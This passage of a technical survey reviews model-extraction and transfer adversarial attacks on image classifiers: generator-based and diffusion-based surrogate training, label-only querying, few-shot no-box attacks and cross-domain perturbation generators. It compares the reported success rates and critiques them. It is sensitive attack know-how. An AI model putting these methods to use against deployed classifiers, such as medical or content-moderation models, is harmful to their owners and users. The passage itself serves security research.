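Sun and colleagues also use a discriminator, trained on about 4,000 proxy photographs of birds or places. They mainly argue that Wang, Yin and colleagues were wrong to push the classes apart. An image that clearly belongs to one class reveals little about where the target's boundaries between classes lie, especially if the target returns only a label. They therefore want images of different classes to be similar, so that the images lie near those boundaries.

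The similarity loss reduces the gap between the surrogate's score for the requested class and its highest score for any other class. If an image scores 9 for the requested class and 1 and 0 for the others, the gap is 8. If the scores are 5, 4 and 0, the gap is 1, and the image is much closer to the surrogate's decision boundary. A separate loss keeps the images in the requested class.

This alone could put every image of a class near the same boundary, for example between cats and dogs. To discourage that, the variety loss takes all images of the requested class, adds up the surrogate's probabilities for each other class, and penalises differences between the totals. For cats, the loss is lowest when some images lie close to the boundary with dogs, some to the boundary with deer and some to the boundary with ships.

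The table shows how much each part added to the success rate of untargeted PGD attacks in the experiments with the photographs of places. The targets were a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. The last row gives the DaST figures for the same targets.

| Generator trained for | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
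| Requested class only | 18.60% | 10.16% | 3.31% | 2.38% |
| + resemblance to proxy images | 28.59% | 24.73% | 27.40% | 20.28% |
| + resemblance and variety | 49.70% | 46.26% | 42.84% | 41.38% |
| + resemblance and similarity | 50.92% | 50.20% | 45.67% | 44.65% |
| All parts | 77.54% | 75.00% | 64.08% | 61.16% |
| DaST | 32.45% | 19.34% | 26.18% | 17.27% |

The second row is close to an ordinary GAN trained on the proxy photographs, and it beats DaST in three of the four columns. Sun and colleagues also plotted success during training and found that an ordinary GAN could overtake DaST, even when DaST used their generator. They suggest that searching the whole space of possible images is inefficient within a limited training budget. The results of their complete method changed little as the number of photographs varied between 1,000 and 5,000.

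With the full method, a target that returned only labels was almost as easy to attack as one that returned probabilities. Success rates differed by under three points on both datasets, whereas having only labels cut DaST's success rate by 34% to 40%. Hiding the probabilities therefore gives little protection against this method.

The experiments do not test the similarity and variety losses without the proxy images, so it is unclear whether these losses would work for an attacker who has no real images. The comparison with Wang, Yin and colleagues' method, which reached 42.31% in the first column, has a similar weakness because their attacker had no photographs.

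Pei and colleagues try to generate images near the surrogate's decision boundary without using any real images. They argue that generators like that of Zhang and colleagues produce images the surrogate already classifies with confidence, so the target usually gives the answer the surrogate predicts and the query is wasted. To avoid this, Pei and colleagues include the variance of the surrogate's class scores in their generator's loss. This variance is lowest when no class stands out. Another term pushes images of the same class apart, since they might otherwise gather at the point where many classes meet.

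When the surrogate and target agree on an image, the attacker flips or rotates it and reuses the target's label instead of querying again. Such images tend to lie far from the target's decision boundary, and in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the target's answer usually stayed the same. The attacker gives extra weight to images on which the models disagree, but leaves them unaltered because a small change could change the target's answer.

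### Changing the surrogate as well as the images

DST, the method of Wang, Qian and colleagues, keeps the contest but changes the measure of disagreement. For each batch, the attacker computes the distance between the target's outputs for every pair of images, and does the same for the surrogate. The new measure combines the difference between these two sets of distances with the KL divergence between the models' outputs for each image. The surrogate therefore also has to learn which images get similar outputs from the target.

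The generator takes only random noise as input, so it does not need class labels or the number of classes. Building the surrogate still requires knowing the number of classes, because it needs one output per class.

The second change is to the structure of the surrogate, which starts as a ResNet, a network whose layers are grouped into blocks. A small gate before each block either runs the block or skips it, and the attacker trains the gates along with the rest of the surrogate. Against MNIST targets, a ResNet-34 surrogate skipped 56% to 74% of its blocks.

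In the ablation on MNIST with probabilities, the distance tables raised the success rate from 48.99% to 59.32%, and the gates raised it further to 70.48%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 21.36% to 24.81% and then to 31.39%. Against the Azure model, the researchers report that the distance tables cut the number of queries from 30 million to 13 million and the gates cut it further to nine million, which is still almost a thousand times as many as Zhang and colleagues reported.

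The gates are most useful to an attacker who doesn't know which architecture to choose. In attacks on an AlexNet trained on MNIST, fixed surrogates of four different depths had success rates from 47.80% to 59.41%. With gates, all four had rates between 68.81% and 70.48%. DST was still ahead when rival methods used the best of five architectures, but by less than two points on CIFAR-10. The gates may be worth more to an attacker than that small lead suggests, because they remove the need to choose an architecture.

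### Slowing the drift

A varied batch does not stop the images from changing between rounds, because every update to the generator changes what the surrogate sees next. Nguyen and colleagues address this with MetaDFME, which uses meta-learning, a way of training a model so that it can adapt to a new task in a few steps. Like DisGUIDE, it has two surrogates and rewards disagreement between them, along with an even spread of classes. Each round has three steps:

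1. The attacker copies the main generator and trains the copy for two steps against the current surrogates.
2. The copy makes the images, the target labels them, and the surrogates learn from these and from stored older ones.
3. The attacker moves the main generator's weights part of the way towards the copy's.

If θ is the main generator's weights and θ̂ the copy's, the last step is:

θ ← θ + ε · (θ̂ − θ)

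The symbol ε is a step size, not a perturbation budget. With ε = 0.1, a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 in the copy moves to 0.51 in the main generator. The copy can therefore target the surrogates' current weaknesses while the main generator keeps what is useful from round to round.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the surrogate's average accuracy in each quarter of the attack, using targets that returned only labels. In the second quarter on CIFAR-10, MetaDFME averaged 76.37% with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.46 points, while DisGUIDE averaged 61.20% ± 2.01. In the first quarter, however, MetaDFME's interval was wider, at ±5.50 compared with ±3.48. These intervals reflect both random swings and steady improvement, so they measure stability only roughly.

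After ten million queries, MetaDFME reached 85.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with DisGUIDE's 81.82% and 50.21%. But with one adaptation step instead of two, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 81.00%, slightly below DisGUIDE's. The comparison between one and two steps used real test images, which the attacker would not have.

DisGUIDE had reported 62.04% on CIFAR-100 with the same number of queries. One likely reason for the difference is that DisGUIDE rescaled the target's data to the range of the generator's output. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately did not do this, because an attacker would rarely know the target's exact input range. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any adversarial images. Less drift should give the attacker a more predictable surrogate, but its effect on transfer success is unknown.

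### What makes a good training image

These papers differ on what the generated images should be like. Zhang and colleagues want them to resemble the target's training data, while DFMS requires only a general resemblance to some other set of images. Sun and colleagues and Pei and colleagues want them near the decision boundary. Wang, Yin and colleagues push the classes apart, then use PGD to move copies of the same images to the boundary, so they disagree with Sun and colleagues partly about whether the generator itself should produce the difficult images.

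The ablations don't settle the question, because none of them swaps one kind of image for the other while keeping everything else the same. They all indicate that a generator needs some control over its classes, but their results differ on how much boundary images help. Adding these images raised success by about four points in the experiments by Wang, Yin and colleagues, while the similarity loss added 18 to 25 points in those by Sun and colleagues. The generator used by Sun and colleagues already had real photographs to imitate, which may have kept its boundary images from turning into noise.

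Success rates are also hard to compare across papers, even for the same target. The table shows untargeted PGD attacks on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, where the attacker can see the target's output probabilities.

| Method | VGG-13 surrogate | ResNet-34 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DaST | 32.45% | 56.25% |
| Wang, Yin and colleagues | 42.31% | 48.94% or 53.91% |
| DST | Not reported | 58.21% |
| Sun and colleagues, with proxy photographs | 77.54% | 79.31% |

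Of the two figures for Wang, Yin and colleagues with ResNet-34, one comes from their own paper and the other from the DST paper. Changing the surrogate raised DaST's reported success by almost 24 points. That is more than twice the advantage that the diversity terms and adversarial images gave over DaST with VGG-13. Only the method that uses real photographs has a result clearly different from the others.

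All but two of these methods train their generator without any real or drawn pictures. The exceptions are DFMS, which uses unrelated images, and the method of Sun and colleagues. All of the methods, including these two, retrain the generator for each new target. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) attributes poor images and slow attacks to this retraining, and uses a pretrained diffusion model instead.

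## Using ready-made diffusion models as the source of images

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to real images and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little and repeats, often for about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind most of these attacks, works on a compressed version of the image called a latent code. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, while its latent code has only 16,384. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers e, which the network receives at every step. Training minimises

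L = ‖ ε − ε̂(z_t, t, e) ‖²

where z_t is the latent code after t steps of added noise, ε is the noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction. Because the prediction depends on e, the prompt steers each step toward a matching image. A decoder then turns the finished code into pixels.

An attacker who uses a ready-made diffusion model needs no queries to train a generator, and even the first images show recognisable objects. The same images can be reused for any target with the same classes. The attacker also knows what each image should show from its prompt, so they can train a surrogate before querying the target. However, a fixed generator does not adapt to find images on which the surrogate and target disagree. The attack is also "data-free" only in the looser sense, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures.

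### Selecting images and varying them

Shao, Meng and colleagues, in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, found two problems with images made from class names alone. Many were drawings, landscapes, close-ups or pictures of text, unlike the target's training photographs. The classes were also uneven: for some of them, a CIFAR-100 target gave fewer than 10% of the images the intended label. Latent Code Augmentation (LCA) therefore looks for a few suitable images and makes variations of them:

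1. The attacker generates images from the class names.
2. They send each image to the target twice, once unaltered and once with slight random noise, and keep it if the answer hardly changes.
3. They store the latent codes of ten such images per class.
4. They randomly alter the stored codes by shifting, rotating, cropping or partly erasing them, or by blending two codes from the same class.
5. Stable Diffusion turns each altered code and its class name into a new image, the target labels it, and the surrogate learns from the answer.

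The second step borrows from membership inference, which is used to infer whether an image was in a model's training set. It relies on a classifier's output changing less when noise is added to its training images than when noise is added to other images. The attacker therefore queries the target with each image and a noisy copy. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker keeps the image when the mean squared difference between the two outputs is at most 0.001. For example, if the target returns (0.90, 0.10) for the original, the attacker keeps the image if the noisy copy gets (0.88, 0.12), a difference of 0.0004, but discards it if the copy gets (0.80, 0.20), a difference of 0.01. If the target returns only labels, the attacker keeps the image when both versions get the same label.

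The test finds images that lie well away from the target's decision boundaries. These can't really be the target's training data, because Stable Diffusion has only just generated them. The published rule also doesn't check whether the target's label matches the prompt, so it can keep a picture of a cat that the target consistently labels as a dog.

Selecting the images takes few queries. On CIFAR-10 it took 389 when the target returned probabilities and 269 when it returned only labels, and on CIFAR-100 it took 5,100 and 4,521. At two queries per candidate, about half of the CIFAR-10 images passed the test with probabilities and about three quarters with labels, so the test is not very strict. Nearly all of the queries go to labelling the variations, out of total budgets of 500,000 for CIFAR-10, one million for CIFAR-100 and three million for Tiny-ImageNet. By these figures, membership inference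 accounts for less than 1% of the total, although Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, blame it for the large number of queries the method needs.

The attacker alters latent codes instead of pixels because shifting or rotating an image's pixels leaves blank areas, which Stable Diffusion copies into the new image. If the blank areas are in the latent code, Stable Diffusion fills them in.

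The table shows what each part contributed to the success of BIM attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

| Images used to train the surrogate | Untargeted, probabilities | Untargeted, labels | Targeted, probabilities | Targeted, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made from class names | 60.85% | 61.88% | 21.47% | 15.48% |
| Selected by the noise test | 65.51% | 66.34% | 25.24% | 18.78% |
| Selected, then varied | 97.59% | 97.98% | 50.46% | 47.46% |

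Most of the gain came from varying the images. Selection may help more than the middle row shows, though, if that surrogate was trained on only the ten stored images per class.

These rates also depend on large perturbations, since the untargeted attacks changed the images by an average ℓ₂ distance of about 4.06. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, a budget of 8/255 allows a distance of at most 1.74 for an image of this size, so the 98% is not comparable with results at that budget. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence. When a ResNet-18 target returned only labels, BIM attacks using LCA's surrogate succeeded 90.65% of the time with an average change of 0.94, compared with 44.72% and a change of 1.19 for DaST. LCA's surrogate was a modified ResNet-34, which may have helped against the ResNet-18. When the targets returned probabilities, PGD attacks succeeded 90.29% of the time against the ResNet-18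 and 82.54% against a VGG-16.

### Pre-training on images made from class names

Shi and colleagues skip the selection. They generate 200,000 images for each dataset from prompts such as "a photo of a church", shrink them to the target's image size, and pre-train a surrogate on them, using the class in each prompt as the label. They query the target only after this pre-training, using equal numbers of images from each class and sending each image once, and then fine-tune the surrogate on the target's outputs.

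Most of the surrogate's accuracy came from the prompts and the images Stable Diffusion made from them, and much less came from the target's labels. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate classified 80.6% of real test images correctly before any query, 81.51% after 5,000 queries and 87.86% after 200,000, compared with the target's 93.92%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose from 45.5% before any query to 60.51% after 150,000.

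The table gives the surrogate's accuracy after fine-tuning. ImageNette and ImageSquawk are ten-class subsets of ImageNet, the latter consisting of birds.

| Data | Queries | Target | Surrogate, labels | Surrogate, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 81.51% | 88.8% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.26% | 69.97% | 83.9% |
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.47% | 73.64% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.89% | 60.51% | 72.3% |
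| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.55% | 45.97% | 58.5% |

The bird classifier is the clearest case. Thirty queries are only three images per class, so nearly all of the 73.64% must come from pre-training. It is harder to explain how 30 lists of probabilities could add another ten points. If the CIFAR-10 figures are right, 5,000 answers with probabilities were more useful than 200,000 labels.

Without pre-training, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached only 47.9% with the same 5,000 queries, but it also trained on far fewer images, since it used only those the target had labelled. The attacker can generate the pre-training images without querying the target, so a cap on queries only partly limits this attack. The surrogate was about six points less accurate with 5,000 queries than with 200,000. But it can't learn the target's particular mistakes from pre-training alone.

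### Whether the earlier methods had a fair chance

Shi and colleagues report that five earlier methods, including DFME, DisGUIDE and MAZE, reach accuracies of only 10.5% to 12.6% with 5,000 queries on the same CIFAR-10 target, which is little better than guessing. These methods were designed for millions of queries, so a budget of 5,000 leaves almost no room for training. In MAZE, for example, a single training round with the published settings takes 2,048 queries, so 5,000 allow only two full rounds. The images that Shi and colleagues show from DFME and DisGUIDE at this budget still look like noise.

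When Shi and colleagues gave the earlier methods 100 times as many queries, or 500,000 on CIFAR-10, their own method's lead over the best of them fell from 69 points to about 32. But 500,000 queries is only a fortieth of DFME's original budget. With their full budgets, generator-based methods come close to the same accuracy. Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% with probabilities and 20 million queries, and Nguyen and colleagues reached 85.24% with labels and ten million. Diffusion images mainly save queries, roughly by a factor of 50 compared with Nguyen and colleagues, and the final surrogate is not much more accurate.

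The comparison also gives only one side the class names and a generator trained on real pictures. A better test would start every method from the same pre-trained surrogate and measure how much each improves it per query. That would separate the value of the prompts from the value of the queries.

### Success of the transfer attacks

For transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues used 150,000 label-only queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their untargeted attacks succeeded 63.54% of the time with FGSM, 66.78% with PGD and 70.79% with BIM. In their tests, the best earlier method, by Zhang and colleagues, reached 33.17%, 49.44% and 55.43% on the same three attacks. But Zhang and colleagues originally reported 98.0% for BIM on CIFAR-10 with only 60,000 queries. Using that figure would reverse the ranking, although the targets may have differed.

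Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile:

- Targeted attacks with labels only succeeded 66.87% of the time with PGD and 70.72% with BIM, practically the same as the untargeted ones. Forcing one particular wrong answer should be much harder, as it was with FGSM (15.78%).
- The appendix says untargeted BIM success rose to 99.32% by 200,000 queries, although the main table gives 70.79% at 150,000. The surrogate's accuracy changed little over that range.
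- The abstract's 98.68% success rate comes from a test with probabilities. In that test, all six of the method's CIFAR-100 rates are exactly 1.00 point higher than its CIFAR-10 rates, and the same is true of DFME's. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a pattern.

The untargeted label-only rates of 64% to 71% are more believable than the headline figure, but they too need repeating.

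The paper also has conflicting evidence on whether a more accurate surrogate attacks better. Accuracy and attack success rose together with more queries. But during pre-training, attack success peaked within the first five passes through the images and then declined while accuracy kept improving. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend stopping pre-training early if the goal is a transfer attack.

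### Larger images

Diffusion models should have their greatest advantage on larger images, because a generator trained from scratch must learn to produce many more pixels. *StolenLoRA* (2025) notes that copying a model that takes 224-by-224 images can take a generator-based attack millions of queries, and that the attack may still fail because of mode collapse. In the paper's own attack, a language model writes varied descriptions of each class, which serve as prompts for Stable Diffusion. The attack copies classifiers whose owners adapted a large pre-trained model by training a small set of extra weights.

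The best evidence on transfer is LCA's result on STL-10, a set of 96-by-96 photographs in ten everyday classes. With 500,000 queries and access to the target's output probabilities, LCA's untargeted PGD attacks on a ResNet-34 succeeded 96.16% of the time, compared with 54.41% for DaST. Large perturbations don't explain this success, since the average ℓ₂ change of 3.15 equals changing every pixel value by about 5 out of 255. But STL-10 is a favorable test, because diffusion models draw birds, cars and ships well.

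### Classes that a prompt cannot describe

Class names are less useful for specialised targets. A factory's classifier might return only a defect code, and a diffusion model may have had too little training data on a medical condition to draw it. Even a familiar name can produce the wrong kind of image. A diffusion model prompted for a photo of a river will probably show it from the bank, while a satellite classifier is designed for images taken from above.

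In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such cases with an attacker who sees only the labels the target returns and has one real image per class. Their method searches for better prompts in rounds. A vision-language model, which represents images and text in the same form, adjusts the prompt to resemble images that the target assigned to the class and differ from images that it did not. The attacker generates ten images from the prompt, sends them to the target and counts how many get the right label. The next round builds on the examples that produced the best prompts.

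In one case, the starting picture for "person" also contained a large dog. The first prompt produced images of dogs, and the target labelled none of them "person". After the method used one of those images as a counterexample, the target labelled every new image "person".

The table shows the surrogate's accuracy after 500 queries per class. The unrelated images were CIFAR-10 pictures for the satellite target and satellite pictures for the CIFAR-10 target.

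| Images sent to the target | Satellite images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 40.1% | 24.4% |
| Made from class names | 51.2% | 27.4% |
| Made from improved prompts | 65.9% | 49.6% |
| Target's own training images | 95.6% | 76.7% |

Using class names as prompts worked poorly for satellite images, as expected, but it also did much worse than using real images on CIFAR-10, where the names are clear. The main problem there seems to have been a lack of variety. By Zhuang and colleagues' measure, the images made from class names covered 40% of the variety in the real data, compared with 76% for images made from the improved prompts.

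The 27.4% also casts some doubt on the results of Shi and colleagues, who reported 47.9% with the same number of queries and no pre-training. Both groups used a ResNet-34 target and a ResNet-18 surrogate. Zhuang and colleagues also tested an attack that generated 50,000 images from the class names and guessed the labels of those it did not send to the target, but it reached only 27.1%. They deliberately did not tune the training, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the 80.6% before any query needs an independent check.

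The worst failure involved a classifier that detects sexual images. Prompts made from the class names produced no such images, and the surrogate's accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing between the two classes. Improved prompts raised it to 73.0%, compared with 92.0% for the target, although the test had only 200 images.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches Stable Diffusion's latent codes for images on which the target's predictions are uncertain, so it doesn't need class names. It uses traffic signs to represent industrial applications. With 2,000 label-only queries, its surrogate's fidelity on the signs was 55.4%, compared with 42.1% for a surrogate trained on public photographs and 38.2% for DFME. With 100,000 queries, its fidelity was 96.1%, slightly below the other two, which reached 96.8% and 97.2% respectively.

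These figures deserve little weight. The search measures uncertainty by the entropy of the target's answer, which is always zero when the target returns only a label, so the search as published has nothing to guide it in the label-only tests. The comparison with DFME is also doubtful. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% fidelity for DFME on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 label-only queries, but Beetham and colleagues got only 68.40% accuracy from it with 20 million.

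Zhuang and colleagues also tried two medical datasets, which they present as examples of the difficulty that arises when the diffusion model has learned little about the subject. But neither they nor Thesia and Suthar tested whether adversarial images transfer, so we can infer little from their results about the risk of such an attack on a hospital's classifier.

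## Building a surrogate without querying the target

Shi and colleagues pre-trained a surrogate on images from a diffusion model before querying the target, then used the target's outputs to improve the surrogate. An attacker without query access cannot carry out the second stage or test the surrogate before using it. The attacker may still have a few suitable images, a public classifier for some other task, or even the network the target's owner started from.

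### Learning from twenty images

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) studies untargeted attacks by an attacker who has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image to be altered.

A classifier trained to tell the two classes apart from only twenty images overfits. Twenty yes-or-no labels contain at most 20 bits of information, and a network with millions of weights can reproduce them in many ways, for example by memorising the background of each picture. Once it gets every training image right, the loss is close to zero and it has little left to learn. In the experiments, such classifiers were right on only 64% to 68% of new images, where guessing would give 50%. Dropout, weight decay and training on altered copies of the images helped little.

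Li and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns an image into a set of features, and its second half, the decoder, turns the features back into an image. An autoencoder can copy its input without learning what the picture shows, so they make the task harder. They either rotate the image by a multiple of 90 degrees or cut it into four tiles and shuffle them, and train the network to restore the original. If T(x) is the altered image, the loss over n images is:

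L = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖ Dec(Enc(T(xᵢ))) − xᵢ ‖²

A third task uses the labels. The attacker picks one image from each class as its prototype, and trains the network to turn every image into the prototype of its class. With m(y) for the prototype of class y, the loss is:

L = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖ Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − m(yᵢ) ‖²

The network learns to turn every image of a class into the same prototype image, so if the classes are cats and dogs, every cat photo should produce the same cat. The strongest version has 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes. When this version was used as a classifier, by picking the prototype nearest to its output, it classified 73.12% of new images correctly. It is unclear why the network overfits less than an ordinary classifier, since the label alone determines which prototype it should produce. Li and colleagues suggest that networks that output images better match the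 structure of natural pictures.

An autoencoder has no class scores to attack, so the attacker derives them from distances. Write d₀ and d₁ for the squared distances from the network's output to the two prototypes. For an image of class 0, the attack raises the loss:

L = −log( exp(−d₀) / (exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁)) )

If d₀ is 1 and d₁ is 3, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the attack reverses the distances, the probability drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. The attacker runs BIM on this loss for 200 steps, then runs the intermediate-level attack (ILA) for 100 steps to push the encoder's features further in the direction BIM found. Skipping BIM and guiding ILA with an ordinary image from the other class was only about one point less effective, so the attack's success depends little on this loss.

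### Comparison with a surrogate trained on the full data

Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet validation images and submitted them to eight ImageNet classifiers. They also attacked the same classifiers using a ResNet-50 trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet training images as the surrogate. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy after the attacks, which was 87.55% on the unaltered images.

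| Surrogate | Budget 0.08 (20/255) | Budget 0.1 (26/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 81.64% | 81.29% |
| Plain autoencoder, 20 images | 65.13% | 57.78% |
| Jigsaw, 20 images | 54.41% | 46.04% |
| Rotation, 20 images | 53.43% | 45.35% |
| Prototypes, one decoder, 20 images | 45.73% | 33.94% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders, 20 images | 43.11% | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50, full ImageNet training set | 39.24% | 36.26% |

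The result at the larger budget, where 20 images appear to work better than 1.2 million, overstates how good the small surrogate is. The attack on the autoencoders included the ILA stage, while the attack on the ResNet-50 used only BIM. ILA was designed to improve transfer, so the ResNet-50 might have done better with it too.

The advantage also disappears when the budget falls from 0.1 to 0.08. The targets' accuracy rose by about 12 points against attacks from the prototype surrogate, but by only three against those from the ResNet-50. At the more common budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, the ResNet-50 would probably be well ahead. Li and colleagues note that their images can show visible moiré-like patterns at a budget of 0.1.

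Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Clarifai's celebrity recognition. With surrogates each trained on ten photographs of two people, they lowered its accuracy from 100% to 15.40% at a perturbation budget of 0.1. With a face-recognition model trained on millions of images as the surrogate, accuracy fell to 14.29%. The gap was wider at a budget of 0.08, where accuracy was 33.67% with the ten-photograph surrogates and 21.85% with the face-recognition model.

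These results show that a transfer attack can still succeed when the attacker can neither obtain the training set nor query the target. But the ImageNet images came from the same benchmark as the targets' training data, so the experiment tests the effect of having few images more than the effect of having images unlike the training data. An attacker whose few photographs differ from the target's data may do worse.

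### Training a perturbation generator on other data

Li and colleagues train a new surrogate for each small group of images. An attacker can instead train one network, called a perturbation generator, that takes any image and returns an altered version in a single pass, clipped to the perturbation budget. During training, a public classifier with fixed weights serves as the surrogate. The generators in DaST and MAZE are different because they turn random numbers into queries.

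Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, train the generator with a relativistic loss, which compares the surrogate's response to the altered image with its response to the original. Write a_k for the surrogate's logit for class k on the original, a′_k for its logit on the altered version and y for the original class. The generator is trained to raise:

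L = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′_k − a_k) )

Ordinary cross-entropy uses a′ alone, so the generator learns little from images that the surrogate classifies confidently. Suppose two classes have logits 6 and 1, and the generator has not yet changed anything. The surrogate gives the first class a probability of 0.993, and the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to its logit is 0.993 − 1, or about −0.007. In the relativistic loss, both differences are zero, so the fraction is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.5, about 75 times as large. If the generator later changes the logits to 3 and 2, the gradient is −0.27 for the ordinary loss and −0.98 for the relativistic loss.

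Naseer and colleagues argue that a generator trained with this loss also learns patterns that don't depend on the training images, an explanation that *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes as a belief. They measured a benefit of seven to nine points when they trained a generator on paintings and tested it on four ImageNet classifiers.

The attack behind the abstract's success rate of about 99% used a surrogate trained on ImageNet, like the targets. Only the generator learned from paintings or comics. With a VGG-16 as the surrogate and a generator trained on paintings, 98.97% of the altered images fooled a VGG-19, but only 47.90% fooled a ResNet-152. Training the generator on ImageNet instead raised these rates to 99.44% and 52.64%. This shows that the generator's training images mattered little once the attacker had a surrogate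 trained on the target's data.

A harder test used ChexNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, as the surrogate, again with ImageNet classifiers as the targets. The table shows the fooling rate, which is the share of images for which the target's prediction changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

| Alteration | VGG-19, 10/255 | VGG-19, 32/255 | ResNet-50, 10/255 | ResNet-50, 32/255 | DenseNet-121, 10/255 | DenseNet-121, 32/255 |
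|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.59% | 61.07% | 18.06% | 47.21% | 17.05% | 39.90% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 88.12% | 22.00% | 62.17% | 20.53% | 59.49% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 87.08% | 31.52% | 69.05% | 29.00% | 63.78% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 87.90% | 33.69% | 71.91% | 31.81% | 71.85% |

At a perturbation budget of 10/255, the generator trained on X-rays did only three to four percentage points better than noise against the ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121. The 88% and 72% rates in the paper's conclusion come from a budget of 32/255, at which noise alone changed the prediction for 40% to 61% of images.

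Comics were more useful than X-rays for training the generator, even though ChexNet had learned only from X-rays. One possible reason is that X-rays contain little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on. Dataset size may also have mattered, since there were about 50,000 comics and only 10,000 X-rays. Sharing an architecture with the target seems to have made little difference, since ChexNet is a DenseNet-121 and the ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest target to fool.

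### Attacking features instead of class scores

An attacker will usually find it easier to start from ImageNet than from chest X-rays, since many ImageNet classifiers are free to download. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents BIA, a method that uses ImageNet to attack classifiers for other tasks.

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier is tied to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a generator trained on its output may learn tricks that work only for those classes. BIA uses the output of a middle layer, which tends to represent more general features. With f for the surrogate's features at that layer, x for the original and x′ for the altered image, the generator is trained to minimise their cosine similarity:

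L = f(x′) · f(x) / ( ‖f(x′)‖ · ‖f(x)‖ )

If an image's features change from (4, 1) to (1, 4), the similarity falls from 1 to 0.47. If they change to (8, 2), the similarity stays at 1 because only their overall strength has changed. The loss needs no labels, so the attacker only has to run images through the public classifier.

Qilong Zhang and colleagues also propose two additions:

- *Random normalisation* changes the brightness and contrast of both images before they enter the surrogate, to imitate other datasets. The chosen settings reduce contrast to about a third of its usual level on average.
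- *Attention* averages the features across all channels at each position and uses the result to weight the comparison. A single channel may respond to the background, but the average usually highlights the main object.

The table shows the accuracy that four coarse-grained classifiers retained under attack at a budget of 10/255, with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate. The last column uses the accuracy drop under BIA with random normalisation to give a lower bound on the attack's success rate among images that the target originally classified correctly.

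| Target's data | Unaltered | PGD | Relativistic generator | BIA | BIA with random normalisation | Minimum success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 79.63% | 66.41% | 57.38% | 52.81% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 48.02% | 32.37% | 22.47% | 20.82% | 72% |
| STL-10 | 77.59% | 74.32% | 72.91% | 69.45% | 67.55% | 13% |
| SVHN house numbers | 96.03% | 94.66% | 92.17% | 90.44% | 88.03% | 8% |

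The house-number classifier was the hardest to attack, which is unsurprising because its images are so unlike most of ImageNet. More surprisingly, the STL-10 classifier was almost as hard to attack, even though STL-10 contains everyday animals and vehicles. Similar subject matter therefore does not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

The fine-grained targets distinguish species of birds, models of cars and types of aircraft. Qilong Zhang and colleagues tested three architectures on each task. The table compares the targets' average accuracy after attacks from four surrogates, all trained on ImageNet.

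| Surrogate | Coarse-grained, BIA | Fine-grained, BIA | Fine-grained, BIA with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.42% | 90.85% | 90.85% |
| VGG-16 | 59.94% | 51.07% | 40.65% |
| VGG-19 | 59.93% | 58.71% | 42.68% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.59% | 47.08% | 41.60% |
| DenseNet-169 | 66.73% | 29.23% | 20.75% |

The DenseNet-169 was the worst surrogate for the coarse-grained targets but by far the best for the fine-grained ones. Even with this surrogate and the attention step, accuracy on the nine fine-grained targets ranged from 3.90% to 40.85%.

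The specialised classifiers were easier to fool than those for ordinary objects. One likely reason is that fine-grained classifiers usually start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. If these targets did, the attacker already had much of the data they were trained on. Image size may also matter, because the specialised classifiers take large photographs, as the surrogates do, whereas three of the four coarse-grained datasets consist of 32-by-32 images. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

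BIA causes errors but does not control which wrong answer the target gives. To control that, the attacker needs to know what the desired class looks like. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator to alter images so that their features in a public network resemble those of the desired class. The method uses 50,000 source images, which can be paintings, and 1,300 images of each desired class. Those 1,300 came from ImageNet's training set, which contains roughly that many per class, so the targeted attack relies on much better data than the absence of queries might suggest.

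### When the target's owner used the same encoder

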